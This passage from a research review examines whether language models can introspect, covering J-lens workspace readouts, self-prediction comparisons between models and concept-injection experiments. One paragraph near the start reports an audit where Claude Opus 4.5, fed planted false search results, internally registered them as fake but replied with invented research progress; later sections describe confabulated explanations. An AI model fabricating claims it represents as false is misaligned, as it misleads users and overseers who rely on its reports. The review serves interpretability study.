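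The count the model reports can therefore differ from the count that guides its writing. The same was true of language. After a swap of "Spanish" for "French", the model said a Spanish passage was in French, but when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. A report can match the J-space and still be wrong about the state that controls the model's behaviour.

A concept can also be in the J-space without appearing in the reply. In a test of Claude Opus 4.5, an auditing agent gave the model false search results reporting that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. As the model read them, the J-lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud", but the model's reply ignored the results and described invented research progress. This resembles the omitted hints, but here the model had apparently represented its suspicion in a form it could have reported. An omission therefore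 doesn't show that a model lacks access to what it leaves out.

Claude's descriptions of experience depend on the J-space too. Gurnee and colleagues removed the strongest J-space contents from some of the middle layers of three Claude models while the models narrated their stream of consciousness, as asked. The models still wrote fluently, but their writing became detached and mechanical. Control changes of the same size had little effect. The models' descriptions of another person's feelings, such as those of someone opening a letter from a long-lost friend, changed in the same way. The J-space therefore seems to support language about experience in general, so the result doesn't show that the models were describing their own states.

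### Published criticism

Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment on the paper and published their responses as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The researchers had seen drafts of the paper, and some of their suggestions led to new experiments, so the commentary is not fully independent of the study.

Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, and two colleagues tried to replicate the findings on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. Swaps had a weak effect on the model's reports. The arithmetic and poetry experiments failed, which Nanda thinks could be due to mistakes by his team or to the model being less capable. On two-step factual questions, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the unspoken step. He suspects the questions were too easy and that pairs such as France and Paris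 have closely related patterns, so changing one partly changes the other.

Nanda is still convinced that models have a working memory for intermediate results and that the J-lens gives an approximate view of it. He expects the lens to miss some concepts and to show others that are not there. The lens can only find concepts that correspond to a single token. The replication suggests that the high success rates for Claude may not hold for other models.

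Butlin, Shiller and colleagues accept that some representations are especially available for report and reasoning, but are not convinced that they form a single system. Several separate mechanisms might make different representations available, and the J-lens would find all of these representations because it selects for influence on later words. If so, accurate reports about one kind of state would be weak evidence that reports about another are reliable.

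### Content and procedure

Claude's accurate reports in these experiments are about which concept is active, such as a sport or a number, but its explanation of how it computed the answer to an addition problem is wrong. Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, compare the addition case to the way people invent explanations for their own behaviour. They suggest that the J-space may give models similarly limited access to their own processing, though they say there is still little evidence for this.

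A model's architecture may help explain why it can misdescribe how it reached an answer. Its procedures depend largely on its parameters, which determine how one feature affects another. When the model writes an explanation, it can draw on activations from earlier tokens. These contain the results of its computations, but not normally a description of the parameters that produced those results.

The J-lens is also better suited to content. It lists words such as "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how they are related. Gurnee and colleagues think that models may organise these concepts in ways the lens cannot detect. Nanda similarly says that the J-lens mainly finds the variables a model stores, rather than the algorithms that compute them. But models may still be able to report things that researchers cannot read with the lens.

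A model could report part of a procedure by naming its intermediate results. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 rose to the top of the J-lens list in that order as the computation moved through the layers. A report listing these numbers would correctly describe the main steps but leave out how the model got 21 from 4 and 17.

The same reasoning makes Claude's explanation of 36 + 59 harder to understand, because "the sum is near 92" is also an intermediate result. Claude may have left out this estimate because it was outside the J-space, as the line length was until someone asked about it. The addition study used an older model and a different method, so it doesn't settle whether that happened. But whether models can report a state may depend on whether it is in the J-space, and they may describe procedures badly because most of the relevant states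 are outside it.

The comparison between content and procedure is also uneven. Human text contains a standard answer to "How did you add those numbers?" but not to "Which sport are you thinking of?", so an internal state can easily influence the second answer. A fairer test would use a task that people explain in two equally common ways. For example, someone might add 36 and 59 by carrying, or by adding 60 and subtracting 1. If a model used both methods, researchers could push it from one to the other, as in the swap from soccer to rugby, and see whether its explanation changed too.

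A model may already be able to report some of its procedures because it represents them as concepts. In another experiment, the researchers told Claude whether its last choice, A, had made it happy or sad, and asked it to consider whether to repeat the choice or switch. Before it answered, words such as "repeat" or "switch" appeared in the J-space, and swapping them reversed its choice. Nanda's team found a possible example in Qwen, where Chinese tokens that mean "what does it mean" became active on ambiguous sentences. Suppressing them made the model less likely to recognise puns. Nanda thinks the tokens may represent a decision to work out the meaning, but he hasn't ruled out that they only indicate confusion.

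Claude's way of adding had no ready-made name, since people don't usually estimate a sum and look up its last digit at the same time. But Anthropic's description of the method is now on the web and could become training data. A later model might explain 36 + 59 correctly by copying that description, without any better access to how it adds.

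## Can a model predict itself better than another model can?

To check a model's account of how it added two numbers, researchers have to trace the computation. Predictions about its own answers are easier to check. If a model says it would name Mount Fuji when asked for a mountain, researchers can ask it for a mountain in a new conversation and see whether it names Mount Fuji.

A correct prediction alone is weak evidence of introspection, because another model might have made the same prediction. Several groups have therefore trained two models, A and B, on a large sample of A's answers and asked both to predict A's answers to new questions. If A does better than B, A may be using information about itself that the training sample doesn't contain. But B might just be the weaker predictor, so researchers repeat the test with the roles reversed. If B then predicts its own answers better than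 A does, a difference in general ability can't explain both results.

Kadavath and colleagues made this comparison for one behaviour, answering trivia questions correctly, and found that only one of their two models had an advantage in predicting itself.

### Predicting one letter of an answer

Binder and colleagues applied the comparison to a wider range of behaviour. In one question, they told the model to suppose it had been asked to complete the words "Near the summits of Mount", then asked for the second character of its response. If the model would have written "Fuji", the correct answer was "u". They also asked whether the model would continue a number sequence with an even number, or choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. They asked for a property of the response because a model could predict the whole response by ignoring the word "suppose" and completing the sentence as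 usual. The models had to answer without first writing out any reasoning.

The researchers trained each model on about 30,000 such questions from six datasets and tested it on six others. For example, a model might be trained to predict the second letter of its Wikipedia completions, then tested on predicting the second letter of its next word in a list of animals. Before training, the models did about as well as always giving the most common answer to each type of question. Training GPT-4o on its own behaviour raised its average accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4%.

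The researchers then trained each model to predict another model's answers. The table shows the results for one pair on the new datasets.

| Model whose answers were predicted | Accuracy of the model itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

GPT-4 also predicted itself better than other models did, but GPT-3.5's advantage was only 0.8 percentage points. More training examples would probably not have closed the larger gaps, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples.

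The outsiders may have had a harder task, however. Their training questions also said "you", but the correct answers came from the other model. GPT-4o had to learn to answer "i" whenever Llama would have written "Kilimanjaro", even if it would have written "Fuji" itself. Binder and colleagues expect tens of thousands of examples to be enough to teach this. But an outsider that never fully stopped answering for itself would also stop improving well below the model's accuracy at predicting itself.

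The self-trained models also got better at predicting how often they would give an answer, although their training examples did not include these frequencies. Suppose a model asked for an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. The second letter is then "a" 70% of the time, but a training example would give only the "a", not the 70%. On a test with lists of animals, self-training reduced the average error in Llama's predicted frequencies from 23.0 points to 8.7, compared with 21.3 after cross-training.

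In another experiment, the researchers took the GPT-4o model they had trained to predict its own answers and fine-tuned it on 1,000 ordinary answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training included no questions about what GPT-4o would say, but it also changed the model's answers to other prompts. On those prompts, its predictions matched its new answers 35.4% of the time and its old ones 21.7%. A model that had only memorised a description of its earlier behaviour should have kept predicting the old answers.

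### Longer answers and changes of mind

The self-trained models failed when the response they had to predict was long. They did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of a story's main character or the length of a response. GPT-4o could not predict even the third word of its own output.

On another task, models predicted themselves well, but no better than outsiders did. Binder and colleagues asked whether a model would abandon its answer when a user replied, "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own reaction with 74.5% accuracy, compared with 50% for the simple baseline, but GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, reached 76.5%. A tendency to give in can be easy to predict from the question and a record of past behaviour, so a model's success at describing itself needs to be compared with an outsider's.

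Self-training also did little for other kinds of self-knowledge. On a broad test of what models know about themselves and their situation, it improved performance on a task about predicting tokens, which resembled the training, but not consistently on other tasks. It did not clearly help models coordinate with copies of themselves either.

### Answering silently first

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models succeed by self-simulation. Asked for the second letter of the word it would write after "the summits of Mount", a model might arrive at "Fuji" in its middle layers, as it would when completing the sentence, then extract the "u" in later layers. This would explain most of the pattern. A model can produce one word internally before it has to reply, but probably not a whole film review. Simulating the answer would also give it some idea of the alternatives, which would explain the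 accurate frequencies. And if fine-tuning changes "Fuji" to "Everest", the simulated answer changes too, so the model doesn't need to learn any new facts about itself.

They did not look inside the models to confirm this. In an open model, researchers could replace the pattern for "Fuji" with the one for "Everest" in the middle layers and see whether the answer changes from "u" to "v". Gurnee and colleagues made a similar swap in Claude, replacing "spider" with "ant".

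As Singh and colleagues argue, self-simulation gives a model privileged access to its silent answer but requires no second-order representation. For example, a person asked for the second letter of the first mountain name that comes to mind can think "Fuji" and say "u" without learning anything about how they chose Fuji.

Self-simulation could still meet the working definition of introspection, since the reply depends on the silent answer through an internal route. But the question causes the model to produce that answer, so the experiment doesn't show that the model can report a state it was already in, such as an intention it formed earlier in a conversation. The model also doesn't have to understand that the question is about itself. One could check whether the word "you" affects accuracy by asking instead for the second letter of the most natural continuation, without mentioning the model.

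### The advantage of being similar

A second explanation is that models predict similar models better. GPT-4o may predict Llama poorly because the two differ in training data and design. Since every model is more similar to itself than to any other, it would predict itself better than another model could, even without special access to its own states.

In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested whether a model predicts itself better than similarity between models would explain. They studied 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, without training any of them to predict itself. Some were nearly identical, trained in the same way from different random starting values. Others came from the same family or had little in common.

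The first experiment concerned grammar. Each item was a pair of sentences that differed in a small way, as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps" do. The researchers measured a model's preference directly from the probabilities it gave the two sentences:

direct preference = log P(first sentence) − log P(second sentence)

If the model assigns the first sentence 20 times the probability of the second, their log probabilities differ by log 20, or about 3. The researchers also asked the model which sentence was better, using several wordings, and calculated its stated preference from the probabilities of the possible replies. For every pair of models, they measured how closely one model's stated preferences matched the other's differences in log probability. If models could introspect on their probabilities, a model's stated preferences should match its own probabilities more closely than they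 match those of a very similar model.

Across 294 sentence pairs on which the models showed some disagreement, a model's statements matched its own probabilities no more closely than those of nearly identical models or others in its family. The statements were slightly less informative about unrelated models. When Song and colleagues controlled for how similar two models' direct preferences were, a model's advantage in predicting itself was, if anything, smaller than similarity alone would suggest.

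In the second experiment, models judged which of two words better continued a text. Some texts came from Wikipedia and recent news, and others were grammatical nonsense or random strings of words. Nonsense has no correct continuation for all models to agree on, so a model had more opportunity to show knowledge of its own preferences. The result was the same as in the first experiment.

These models judged grammar well above chance, whether measured by their statements or their probabilities, but the two often disagreed about particular sentences. In the first experiment, the correlation between them never exceeded 0.25, even within one model. A model may judge a sentence using what it has learned from people writing about grammar, rather than the probabilities it uses to write.

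The weak correlation also limits what we can conclude from the experiments about Binder and colleagues' result. If models barely report their probabilities, a self-advantage has little chance to appear. Self-training might have taught them to report these probabilities. Comparing the probabilities of two whole sentences is also a different task from predicting what it would say next, which a model can do by silently completing the sentence.

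Similarity and self-simulation are also hard to separate. A model nearly identical to GPT-4o could predict GPT-4o's behavior by silently answering the question itself. It would usually be right, so a comparison of overall accuracy might show no advantage for GPT-4o. The informative questions are those the two models would answer differently. If GPT-4o would write "Fuji" and the other model "Everest", we can't infer from their similarity whether GPT-4o will predict the letter from "Fuji" or the one from "Everest".

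The changed-behaviour experiment came close to this. The fine-tuned GPT-4o and its earlier version were very similar, and on prompts where their answers differed, the fine-tuned model's predictions matched its own answers more often than the earlier version's. This is better evidence than the comparison with Llama that the model has access to its own computation. It would be stronger still if the researchers had also trained the earlier version to predict the new one.

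In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey interprets the two studies together and accepts that models are better at modelling themselves than other models are. He attributes this to each model's access to the abstractions it has learned, and does not think it demonstrates explicit awareness of its own processing. Singh and colleagues make a related point about models trained to describe activations. A model already computes with its own representations, while an outsider has to learn to translate them, so any advantage the model has is partly due to its architecture.

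### Guessing the temperature

The temperature case, in which Gemini judged its own sampling temperature from a sentence it had written, allows a comparison without any training. When Comșa and Shanahan asked for an estimate without such a sentence, Gemini usually denied having a temperature setting and sometimes confused it with body temperature.

In a later study with Harvey Lederman, Song and colleagues found that such temperature estimates depended mostly on whether the prompt asked for a factual or a crazy sentence. Three of the four models were also more likely to report a high temperature after writing about a fictional creature than about an elephant.

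In their comparison with outsiders, where no model beat chance, each model judged the temperature in the same response as the sentence it wrote, then judged its sentences again in a separate conversation. If the model had retained any useful trace of how it chose its words, its first judgement should have been the most accurate. It was not, so there is no advantage here for either explanation to account for.

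Comșa and Shanahan point out that a model could write and assess its sample sentence in a hidden stretch of reasoning, so the user would see only the estimate. This would make the process look more like introspection, but an outsider could still ask the model for a sentence and assess it the same way.

### A claim of access without training

*Me, Myself, and π* makes a stronger claim than Binder and colleagues did. It reports that frontier models have privileged access to their own behaviour without any training in self-prediction. Its test suite, Introspect-Bench, contains 796 items of four kinds:

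- The model predicts a particular word of its answer, such as the second.
- It predicts which side of an ethical dilemma it will favour after reasoning step by step.
- It reads a text it has written and picks the prompt that produced it from several paraphrases.
- It writes clues to a secret word, and a fresh copy of the model tries to guess the word.

Naphade and colleagues compared how well each model predicted itself with how well other models predicted it. Models generally predicted themselves better, and a difference this large would occur only about 2% of the time if there were no real effect. This answers one objection to the earlier study, because nobody had trained these models on examples of their own behaviour.

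The study by Naphade and colleagues does not answer the similarity objection. The outside models, such as Grok, Gemini and GPT-4o, included no near twins, and the study did not adjust for how similarly any two models behaved. It also used tasks on which the models gave very different answers. This makes it harder to succeed by knowing a standard answer, but it also makes a model's own answer a poor predictor of another model's answer. A model that made its predictions by silently answering each question would therefore do better on itself than on others, by a wider margin than if the models usually agreed.

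In the clue game, a model may succeed with a fresh copy of itself just because the two are similar. If one associates "harbour" with "Sydney", so will the other, and neither has to represent that association as its own. Nearly every model also scored above 90%, which leaves little room for differences between them.

The dilemmas look more promising, because the model has to predict a decision that normally follows long reasoning. The researchers asked GPT-5.2 for its immediate judgement of each dilemma, and separately for a prediction of what it would conclude after careful thought. The predictions were much closer than the immediate judgements to the model's actual conclusions, as measured by KL divergence, which is how far one set of probabilities is from another. Naphade and colleagues conclude that the model has latent access to its longer-term behaviour.

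Another possibility is that asking for a prediction makes the model more cautious. Suppose it favours option A with a probability of 60% after reasoning, but its immediate judgement is 95%. The divergence between the two is about 0.56. A prediction of 70% would reduce the divergence to 0.023, but always answering 50% would reduce it to 0.020, so the improvement need not show foresight. The researchers had kept only the dilemmas on which three other models disagreed strongly, so a careful reasoner may often end up with a moderate view. They could test the caution explanation by asking GPT-5.2 to predict what another careful model would conclude, then comparing that prediction with GPT-5.2's own conclusions.

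They also looked for a mechanism in a smaller model, Qwen3-32B. At layer 60, its attention was spread over more of the text when it predicted its conclusion than when it judged immediately. Copying the more spread-out pattern into the immediate judgement reproduced 23.9% of the difference between the two outputs. So the attention pattern affects the answer, but this doesn't show that it gives the model access to its future reasoning. The prediction prompt was also much longer, which may have spread the attention by itself.

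The claim that privileged access arises without explicit training rests partly on the fine-tuning experiment with random first words, whose result has a simpler explanation. Introspect-Bench adds evidence that models without that training predict their own behavior better than unrelated models can. It would need to compare very similar models, as Song, Mahowald and Hu did, to show that this is privileged access.

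### Predicting the effect of a changed prompt

Newer studies have tested behaviour that is harder to simulate in one step. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) asked models whether a change to a prompt would change their answer. In one example, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered 623 to a maths problem. After the researchers added a short misleading statement, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten trials and Gemini in all ten. Each model had been shown both versions of the prompt and had predicted that its answer would stay the same.

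Training improved smaller models' predictions of their own behaviour, but privileged access did not consistently explain the improvement. After Zeng and colleagues trained models to estimate how often a change would alter an answer, Qwen predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did. Another pair, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, showed an advantage for self-prediction.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) used mistakes and other odd behaviour that models showed on real users' prompts. For instance, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict the effects of changes like this. A model trained to predict its own behaviour did no better than one trained to predict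 the other's. Both models are small, and GPT-3.5 had shown almost no advantage even at predicting single letters, so the result may not hold for larger models.

Some evidence points the other way. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measured how much a model's explanation of an answer helped a reader predict its behaviour. The model's own explanations helped 0.8 to 4.4 points more than explanations from models in other families, even when those models were stronger. Some models might have drawn on written reasoning that the other models couldn't see, but the advantage also appeared in Gemma 3, which does not produce such reasoning. As in Introspect-Bench, however, the other models all came from different families, so similarity could account for some or all of the difference.

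General tendencies are harder still for a model to predict. In *Strangers to Themselves*, models predicted how often they would do things such as abandon a correct answer under pressure. A model's predictions correlated almost as well with other models' behaviour (0.25) as with its own (0.27). The models did differ in ways they could have known about. On one set of tasks that required them to follow company policies, nearly all the reliably measurable variation was specific to the model. Showing a model its own record improved its predictions, but an outside model given the same record made better ones.

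*Strangers to Themselves* also trained four models on their own behaviour, following Binder and colleagues. The models got better at predicting single answers, but not at predicting broader tendencies. The training also changed their behaviour, so some predictions described the model as it had been before training. The paper suggests that a model can simulate a single answer while processing the question, but that no single computation contains the rate at which it gives in across hundreds of conversations. To report that rate, the model would need to have learned it as a fact about itself, or to run something like those conversations first.

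## Can models notice a concept placed in their activations?

When a model predicts a letter of its next answer, the question produces the state that the model reports. Lindsey avoids this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* by adding a known concept to the model's activations and asking whether it notices anything. The prompt is the same whether or not he has added a concept, so someone who read only the prompt could only guess whether he had added one.

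### Building and injecting a concept vector

Lindsey builds most of his concept vectors with the "Tell me about" method, using the activations h in one layer at the last token before the reply:

v(bread) = h("Tell me about bread.") − average of h("Tell me about w.") over other words w

The average contains whatever the prompts have in common, such as the form of the request, so subtracting it should leave mainly what relates to bread.

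He then starts a new conversation. The prompt explains that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into the model's network and asks whether it detects one. Meanwhile, he adds the bread vector to the residual stream in the layer it came from:

h′ = h + s · v(bread)

Here s is the strength of the injection, so at s = 2 he adds twice the difference he measured. The injection begins just before the question and continues through every token of the reply. In control trials he adds nothing.

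He can also make a vector from two prompts that differ in one respect. For example, he subtracted the activations for an ordinary prompt from those for the same prompt in capital letters. When he injected the result, Claude Opus 4.1 said it noticed an injected thought that seemed related to loudness or shouting.

A vector may carry more than the intended concept. Lindsey records the model's activations when it is about to talk about bread, so the bread vector may also contain something like an intention to talk about bread. He accepts that his vectors could have meanings he doesn't know about.

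### How often Claude noticed

Lindsey tested nine Claude models with 50 randomly chosen words and used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge the replies. A model succeeded only if it replied coherently, said it detected a thought before mentioning the concept, and named the concept correctly. Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer, roughly two thirds of the way through the network. Opus 4 did about as well, and the other models did worse.

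None of the released models claimed to detect a thought in 100 control trials. The true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%, since a model with that rate would produce none in 100 trials about one time in 20. But false alarms can't explain a 20% success rate, because the model would also have to name the right word by luck.

Choosing the best layer and strength after seeing the results tends to exaggerate a success rate. Lindsey later used the chosen layer with new sets of 50 words from different categories, and Opus 4.1 had some success with every category. It did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal".

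How the model failed depended partly on the strength of the injection. When the injection was weak, Opus 4.1 usually said it detected nothing. When it was too strong, the concept dominated the reply. With "vegetables" injected, for instance, the model wrote that "fruits and vegetables are good for me". Sometimes the concept affected the reply even though the model denied noticing it. With "ocean" injected, it said it detected no thought and added that the ocean remained calm. An injected pattern can therefore influence what a model says without the model being able to report it.

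Random vectors were less effective. The model detected them only once they were as large as a concept vector at strength 8, and even then in only nine of 100 trials. The gap between this 9% and the 20% for concept vectors probably understates the difference, because the 20% counts only trials in which the model also named the concept correctly. A random vector has no known meaning to name, so the 9% counts detection alone. The size of a disturbance therefore doesn't seem to be all that matters, although the next section considers cruder signals that might explain the difference.

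Lindsey also made negative concept vectors by reversing the sign of every number in the ordinary ones. At strength 4, they worked about as well as the originals. The model said it noticed words such as "mirror", "home" and "Pennsylvania", in no clear pattern. Nobody knows what the negative of a concept such as "bread" means to a model, so these names can't be checked. Lindsey suspects the model confabulated them, though it may have been right that something was there.

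Base models often claimed to detect a thought when there was none, and no base model had a net success rate above zero. Among the assistants, more capable models did not consistently perform better. Lindsey also tested versions of the models that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals. Some of these gave many false alarms, and those from the Opus 4 version were most often about an apple or an elephant.

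### Why the "yes" matters more than the name

The bread vector can supply the word "bread" directly, so Lindsey isn't surprised that a model names the concept once it has said that it detects one. It is harder to explain why the vector changes the start of the reply from "I don't detect" to "I notice". To make that change, the model must compute something about the vector, such as whether it fits the rest of the conversation.

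The model has to say "yes" before it mentions the concept, because otherwise it could infer the injection by reading its own output. In one trial with the concept injected in a late layer, Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything and said that its mental state felt like its "typical amphitheaters". It then remarked that this was odd and correctly reported an injected thought about amphitheaters. Anyone reading the reply could have reached the same conclusion, so Lindsey did not count such cases as successes.

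A model might also say "yes" because it is planning ahead. If the bread vector makes it more likely to talk about bread, claiming to detect a thought is the easiest way to bring the subject up. Lindsey tested this with a prompt that told the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. The model could then mention bread after either answer, but its success rate was still 18% in 50 trials. He also found that the vectors did not make the model say "yes" to unrelated questions.

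These results depend on telling the model about injections. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it said yes in 42% of trials with an injection and 20% of trials without one. Only two of the 50 replies in the injection trials suggested that the model had noticed the injected concept.

He also asked the models, "What are you thinking about?" Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 named the injected concept much more often than other models. This is weaker evidence, because the injected concept can directly make the model say its name, as in the sport-naming test.

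### Telling an injected concept from text

An injected bread vector could make the model behave as though it had read the word "bread". To test this, Lindsey showed models an unrelated sentence and injected a concept only at its tokens. In one version, he asked the model which word it thought about while reading the sentence. In another, he asked it to copy the sentence.

For the first question, a judge picked the word closest to the model's answer from a list of ten, so guessing would succeed 10% of the time. The copied sentence had to match the original exactly. All the models got both answers right at rates well above chance, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. Opus 4.1 again performed best when the injection was about two thirds of the way through the network.

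The injection had ended before the reply began, so the model had to retrieve the concept from the positions where Lindsey had placed it. This removes one weakness of the first experiment, in which the vector was still influencing the model's words as it answered. But the question assumed that the model had thought of a word, so the model did not have to decide whether anything had happened.

Lindsey finds the result unsurprising because a network's middle layers already hold more abstract information than the words on the page, and a model constantly has to select the right information for a task. One set of attention heads, the components that fetch information from earlier tokens, may retrieve the text while another retrieves the concept. He does find it notable that the word "think" is enough to direct the model to the concept. Other wording matters too, since the Opus models did much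 worse when he removed the instruction to answer immediately.

### Making a forced word seem intended

Developers can write the start of a model's reply and let the model continue, which is called prefilling. Lindsey used this to study whether models check their own earlier states without being asked to introspect. He showed the model a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but prefilled the reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When he then asked whether the model had meant to say that word, the model usually answered that it was an accident.

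He then repeated the conversation while injecting the bread vector at the tokens of the original sentence, before the forced reply. Opus 4.1 accepted the word as its own much more often. Injecting a different word, or injecting "bread" after the forced reply, did not have this effect. The model could still copy the sentence correctly, so the vector had not simply replaced the text.

According to Lindsey, this shows that the model compares the forced word with what it had been preparing to say. If it worked out its likely answer again from the sentence alone, changing its earlier activations would make no difference. But the injection also changes how later layers represent the sentence. A model that used this altered representation to judge whether "bread" was a natural response might say yes without consulting any record of its intention. Lindsey acknowledges that the model could draw on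 anything between the raw text and a fully formed intention.

When the model accepted the word, it also invented a reason for thinking of bread. In one case it rejected its own explanation as too strange and withdrew the claim. The patient who said he was getting up for a Coke also invented a reason for what he did, but the model's claim that it meant to say the word did depend on a real internal state, the planted one. Its account of where the word came from could only be made up.

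In Opus 4.1, this effect was strongest when the concept was injected slightly past the middle of the network. Injections two thirds of the way through, which worked best in the two earlier experiments, had no effect on whether the model accepted the word. Lindsey concludes that the model probably uses different mechanisms for these tasks, so success at one would not reliably predict success at another.

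### Thinking of aquariums on request

In his fourth experiment, Lindsey asked models, without injecting anything, to write a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". He measured how closely their activations lined up with the vector for that word, then compared this with what happened when he told them not to think about it. Every model represented the word more strongly when told to think about it, and most still represented it somewhat when told not to. Promising a reward for thinking about aquariums had a similar effect. Merely mentioning aquariums in a positive or negative sentence had much less effect.

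In Opus 4.1, the pattern disappeared by the last layer, so it had almost no influence on the next word. In older models, it was still present there, as if they were about to say it. Lindsey includes this experiment as evidence about control but notes that it may not require introspection, because the model may use the mechanism that normally prepares it to talk about a requested topic.

Anthropic found similar effects with the J-lens, its method for listing the words a model is ready to output. Claude was told to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. "Nine" appeared in the middle of the network and "seven" in later layers, though the written sentence contained no arithmetic. When told not to think about something, Claude often represented it anyway, along with words such as "damn" and "failure". Anthropic suggests that Claude may be recognising its own lapse.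 But human writing about unwanted thoughts also contains such words, so Claude could be associating them with the situation. Researchers could test this by giving the same instruction while artificially suppressing the forbidden concept. If "damn" still appeared, it would not be a response to the lapse.

### A signal hidden by a "no"

All the results on injected concepts so far come from what Claude models wrote. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, looked for weaker signs of detection in an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They injected one of nine concepts while the model processed the first part of a conversation, which included a reply they had written in advance. They then stopped the injection and asked the model whether it detected a thought in its previous message.

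The conversation was identical with and without an injection, so the model couldn't tell from the text whether one had occurred. There was also no vector acting on the model when it answered, so any difference in its answers had to come from the stored results of its earlier computation. The researchers measured the probability of "yes" as the next word rather than waiting for a written answer.

With a plain explanation of the procedure, that probability was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. Someone reading only the replies would almost always see "no" and conclude that the model had noticed nothing. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues looked inside the model with the logit lens, which applies the model's final scoring step to an earlier layer. The J-lens does the same after estimating how later layers will transform the activations. But a difference between injected and ordinary conversations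 appeared around layer 48 of 64, well after the layers where the concept was injected. The difference was largest around layers 58 to 62 and fell sharply in the last two or three layers.

The researchers then added a document to the first message. It explained how information from earlier tokens reaches later ones, argued that such a network can introspect, and quoted the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% with an injection but only to 0.8% without one.

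They also tested whether the model could tell which concept they had injected, by giving it a numbered list in random order and reading its choice from layer 62. Always picking correctly among nine equally likely concepts would convey log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits of information. The model's choices conveyed 0.61 bits without the document and 1.05 with it. Accuracy varied widely between concepts. With the document, the model chose "programming" in 99.7% of the trials where it was correct, but also in 43% of all trials. It chose "bread" in only 0.2% of the trials where bread was correct. In a forum post on the work, the same team (vgel, Vaněk and colleagues) adds that the model could not reliably name a concept without the list.

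Pearson-Vogel and colleagues describe the behaviour as "concept-specific intervention reporting". They mean that traces of the concept remain in the stored activations and that later processing uses these traces to answer. They don't claim that the model represents the traces as its own states.

### What reading about introspection changes

The document is the same in every conversation, so the model can't use it to work out which ones contain an injection. A rough calculation suggests that the document's main effect is not to make the model more willing to say "yes" regardless of injection. Without the document, the injection raises the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%, which multiplies the odds by about 1.5. With the document, the probability is 0.8% before any injection, and the same multiplication would raise it to about 1.2%. It actually rises to 39.9%, which multiplies the odds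 by about 80. These are averages over concepts, so the exact ratio means little, but the document clearly made the answer depend much more on the injection.

The document did this without changing the model's parameters. The signal was also present in later layers under other prompts, so the document probably helped the model use information it already had. A passage about introspection can therefore strengthen the link between a model's words and its internal state, at least for the length of a conversation.

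The passage doesn't have to be about introspection to help, however. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tried four ways of describing the injection and six choices of passage, including none. They scored each combination by averaging the probability of "yes" when there was an injection and the probability of "no" when there wasn't, so chance is 50%. When they asked vaguely whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", the model scored 68% with no passage and 84% with meaningless Latin filler, the highest score of any combination. When they falsely said that they had changed the model's weights, it did about as well as when they told the truth, so it apparently couldn't tell what kind of intervention it had undergone.

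The vague question may also be easier because a model can answer it without recognising that anyone put the concept there. If a pattern for "love" is still present, the model can report that a concept seems salient.

Larger models responded differently to the document. The table gives the scores when the researchers described the injection correctly.

| Model | No document | Document on AI introspection |
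|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 50.1% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55% | 88.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.2% | 37.9% |

For the larger Qwen model, documents on other subjects helped about as much as the one on introspection. Llama got worse after reading about introspection because it claimed to detect an injected thought in 97% of the conversations without one. Its score implies that it said "yes" in only about 73% of the conversations with one, so its answers still depended on its internal state, but in the wrong direction. We might expect this if Llama mainly learned from the document that "yes" was the appropriate answer.

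A model's "no" is therefore weak evidence that it has no signal to report, and its "yes" means little until researchers have measured how often it says "yes" to the same prompt with no injection. Training could cause the same problem. Lindsey's paper and many discussions of it are now on the web, and a later model may have learned from them that models sometimes detect injected thoughts. That model might be better at reporting a real injection, like Qwen, or more likely to report one that didn't happen, like Llama.

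### Embellished reports and artificial states

Models that correctly report an injected concept usually add details that an experimenter can't verify. When Lindsey injected "algorithms", Opus 4.1 compared the experience to someone turning on a light in a dark room full of tools. In other trials, it described a thought as overly intense or claimed an emotional response. Lindsey cautions that these details may be embellishments, and that the experiment verifies only that the model detected a concept and named it correctly. The added details resemble how people write about their inner lives, so a single reply may contain both introspection and imitation.

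Researchers could check one of these details, the word "intense", because they control the strength of the injection. They could inject the same concept at different strengths and see whether the model describes the stronger injections as more intense. If so, the word would reflect the strength of the injection; if not, it would be a confabulation in an otherwise accurate report.

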